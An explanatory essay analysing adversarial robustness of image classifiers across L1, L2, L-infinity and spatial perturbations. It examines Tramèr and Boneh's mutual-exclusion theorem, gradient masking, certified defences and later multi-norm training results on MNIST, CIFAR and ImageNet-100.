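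The thresholds explain the reversal. A gradient measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. A background pixel at 0 is so far below 0.3 that a tiny change has no effect on the three filters, and their gradient is exactly zero. The attack therefore can't detect from the gradient that pushing this pixel past 0.3 would have a large effect. Researchers call this gradient masking. It doesn't hinder L-infinity attacks, because they can't push a background pixel past the threshold anyway, and the loss within their range is smooth, though rather flat.

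Masking becomes a bigger problem when someone trains a network against several attacks, because adversarial training normally uses gradient-based attacks to generate its examples. Thresholding then lowers the training loss both by resisting L-infinity attacks and by hiding L1 and L2 adversarial examples from the attacks used in training. Against a gradient-based L2 attack, the L-infinity-trained network reaches 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the L2-trained network. Under all the L2 attacks together, its accuracy falls to 11.3%, compared with 71.8% for the L2-trained network. Tramèr and Boneh found that their jointly trained networks also learned to threshold.

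I would treat the last row of the MNIST table as optimistic. That network's accuracy is 72.1%, 70.0% and 69.6% under three separate L1 attacks, but 62.6% under all three together. Each attack breaks images that the others miss, so a fourth might break more. The L1-trained network has 78.6% accuracy under the strongest single attack and 78.5% under all of them together.

At face value, the jointly trained network averages 67.2% over L-infinity and L1. Tramèr and Boneh consider this poor and attribute it partly to gradient masking. They suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which takes a lot of computation, or extending certified defences to several norms.

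A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some budget changes the answer on a given image, so gradient masking can't inflate its measured robustness. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reports the first networks with non-trivial certificates against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations at once, on four datasets. These networks are linear within each of many small regions of the input space, so inside a region the distance to the decision boundary is the ratio of a score to a dual norm, as it is for a linear classifier. Training pushes both the region's borders and the decision boundary away from each training image, in L1 and in L-infinity distance. Certificates like these rule out strict exclusion at the budgets they cover, but certified budgets tend to be much smaller than those networks withstand in tests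 against actual attacks.

### CIFAR-10 in 2019

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each. Tramèr and Boneh used the same budgets for them as in their combined-attack test, 4/255 for L-infinity (about 0.016) and 2000/255 for L1 (about 7.8). A perturbation within the L-infinity budget can have an L1 norm as high as 48, so the budgets alone don't rule out mutual exclusion.

| Network trained against | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Average of the two attacks |
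|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 43.7% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 59.8% |
| Both, using the worse attack on each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

(The averages are calculated from the two accuracies. Tramèr and Boneh print 44.9% and 60.0% for the two networks trained on one attack, slightly more than their own figures give.)

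If the two attacks could turn every example and one from another class into the same input, the proof of Theorem 1 would cap the average at 50%, even with ten classes. The jointly trained network is above that cap and far above the 10% that a constant guess would get. Because the cap would apply to every classifier, this one network is enough to show that it doesn't hold for these images.

The L1-trained network has 53.4% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, although its training included none. On the toy distribution, a network with its 66.2% accuracy against L1 attacks could have at most 33.8% against L-infinity attacks.

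The jointly trained network is still modestly less accurate than a hypothetical network that matched the best specialist on each attack. The hypothetical network would have accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2%, an average of 68.6%, which is 4.5 points above the jointly trained network's average. Its union accuracy could be at most 66.2%, compared with the 61.1% given earlier for the jointly trained network.

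The union accuracies also make it possible to work out how many images survive one attack and not the other:

| Network trained against | Survive both | Only L-infinity | Only L1 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 16.4% | 54.6% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| L1 | 53.1% | 0.3% | 13.1% | 33.5% |
| Both | 61.1% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 32.9% |

Only the first row's results closely resemble those of sign(x0) on the toy distribution. The jointly trained network withstands exactly one attack on just 6% of images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

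With a sample of 1,000 images, these figures have an error of about three percentage points either way. Gradient masking doesn't seem to affect the L1 figures, because the gradient-free attack is much weaker than the gradient-based one, as expected when gradients are informative. The jointly trained network keeps 83.4% accuracy under the gradient-free attack and 63.1% under the gradient-based one. The L-infinity figures come from a single attack, projected gradient descent, and a stronger one would probably lower them somewhat. But better attacks would have to lower the average by 14 points to bring it down to 50%.

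Tramèr and Boneh also found that their jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. They wonder whether the networks memorize more because they fail to find features that survive both attacks, which is possible. Accuracy on the training images is therefore not evidence for or against exclusion, since a network can also memorize a sample from the toy distribution.

### Specialists can look exclusive when the data are not

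Two networks that each do well against their own attack and very badly against the other do not show that the two kinds of robustness exclude each other. Tramèr and Boneh's experiments with rotations and shifts show why. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and trained networks against these, against L-infinity noise, or against both. The entries for the networks trained against one type of attack follow from the averages and the best single-attack accuracies that Tramèr and Boneh report.

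| Dataset | Network trained against | L-infinity | Rotations and shifts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 91.4% | 0.2% | 45.8% |
| MNIST | Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 94.6% | 47.3% |
| MNIST | Both | 89.6% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 71.0% | 9.0% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 82.6% | 41.3% |

All four networks trained on a single attack average below 50%, as they would if robustness to the different perturbations were mutually exclusive. Yet training on both attacks gives 87.6% on MNIST and an average of 72.4% on CIFAR-10. A network's failure against an attack it wasn't trained on therefore shows what its training procedure produces, not whether another network could resist both attacks.

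The same caution applies to Croce and Hein's remark that L-infinity-trained networks are no more robust than ordinary ones to perturbations in other norms. The MNIST figures under L1 are consistent with this (12.1% versus 12.4%), but on CIFAR-10 the L-infinity-trained network does slightly better than the undefended one (16.4% versus 0.0%). Neither result is evidence about whether L-infinity and L1 robustness exclude each other.

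### Larger budgets and newer networks

Recent work on CIFAR images mostly uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255, twice the 2019 value, and an L1 budget of 12, about 1.5 times the 2019 value. The numbers below are therefore not comparable with those above.

*Robust CurveMoE* tests networks on CIFAR-100 at these budgets, and on ImageNet-100, which has larger images, at 4/255 for L-infinity and 75 for L1. It trains one network against L1 attacks and another against L-infinity attacks, then finds a curve of networks connecting them. Networks near either end keep that end's robustness, and L2 robustness peaks at two points in between. This looks like a gradual trade-off. The final network combines parts from several points on the curve and uses a small router to choose among them for each input.

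| Dataset | Clean | L1 | L-infinity | Average of L1 and L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 58.3% | 28.4% | 19.7% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 73.6% | 67.6% | 42.0% | 54.8% |

The CIFAR-100 average is far below 50%, but that doesn't show that L-infinity and L1 robustness exclude each other. The network is right on only 58.3% of clean images, a constant guess would be right on 1%, and one network's low score doesn't prove that a better network can't exist.

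On ImageNet-100, an earlier method has almost the same L-infinity accuracy (40.5%) as the newer one, but its L1 accuracy is 25 points lower, at 42.2%. If the earlier method had already reached a hard limit on combined robustness, the newer one could not have gained 25 points against L1 without losing L-infinity accuracy. At least part of the trade-off in such figures therefore comes from the training method.

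The ImageNet-100 average is also less reliable than it looks. The accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that doesn't target the router, but an attacker can also exploit the way the router picks a specialized part for each input. When Zhang and Wang, who designed the network, ran an L-infinity attack that steers inputs to the part specialized for L1, accuracy fell to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, which lowered the ImageNet-100 average to 52.9%. A version of the network that allowed more specialized parts did better under AutoAttack, with 69.3% against L1 and 47.5% against L-infinity, but the steering attack cut its L-infinity accuracy to 15.7% and its average from 58.4% to 42.5%.

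For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report only the average accuracy over three norms, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They start from a network trained against L-infinity attacks, which averages 31.1%, and train it for ten more epochs on 21 kinds of attack. Six ways of doing this give averages between 52.9% and 54.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Because the average includes L2 accuracy, it doesn't show whether L1 and L-infinity together would pass 50%. But L2 accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and even if the two were equal, L1 and L-infinity would still average at least 36%, well above the 10% of a constant guess.

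### How later papers use the theorem

Wang and colleagues describe mutually exclusive perturbations, Tramèr and Boneh's term, as a "fundamental limitation" on training one network against many attacks. This claim is much broader than Theorem 1. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, further training raised average accuracy across all 21 attacks from 33.5% to between 51% and 52%.

Others cite the same 2019 paper for different reasons. Croce and Hein cite it for a positive result rather than a limit, as one of only two papers to have shown non-trivial robustness against several kinds of adversarial example. *Robust CurveMoE* cites it for its training method.

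Tramèr and Boneh bear some responsibility for the broad reading. Their caution about simple distributions concerns whether adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They are bolder about the trade-off between attacks, writing that its existence in such a simple task suggests it may be common in more complex settings, and that the poor L1 and L2 robustness of the L-infinity-trained MNIST network may be inevitable. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with the first conjecture. The second has less support, since the jointly trained MNIST network gets 62.6% against L1 while keeping 71.7% against L-infinity, even if masking inflates the L1 figure.

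Wang and colleagues also measured conflicts between attacks directly by training the L-infinity-trained network for three more epochs against one attack at a time and recording how its accuracy against each of the others changed. Training against an L1, L2 or L-infinity attack helped against most of the semantic attacks, such as fog and blur, while training against most semantic attacks hurt robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. Mutual exclusion can't be lopsided in this way, because it means that no classifier resists both attacks. The measurements show what a few epochs of training do to one network. The 2019 CIFAR-10 networks are lopsided too, with the L1-trained one keeping 53.4% accuracy against L-infinity attacks and the L-infinity-trained one only 16.4% against L1 attacks.
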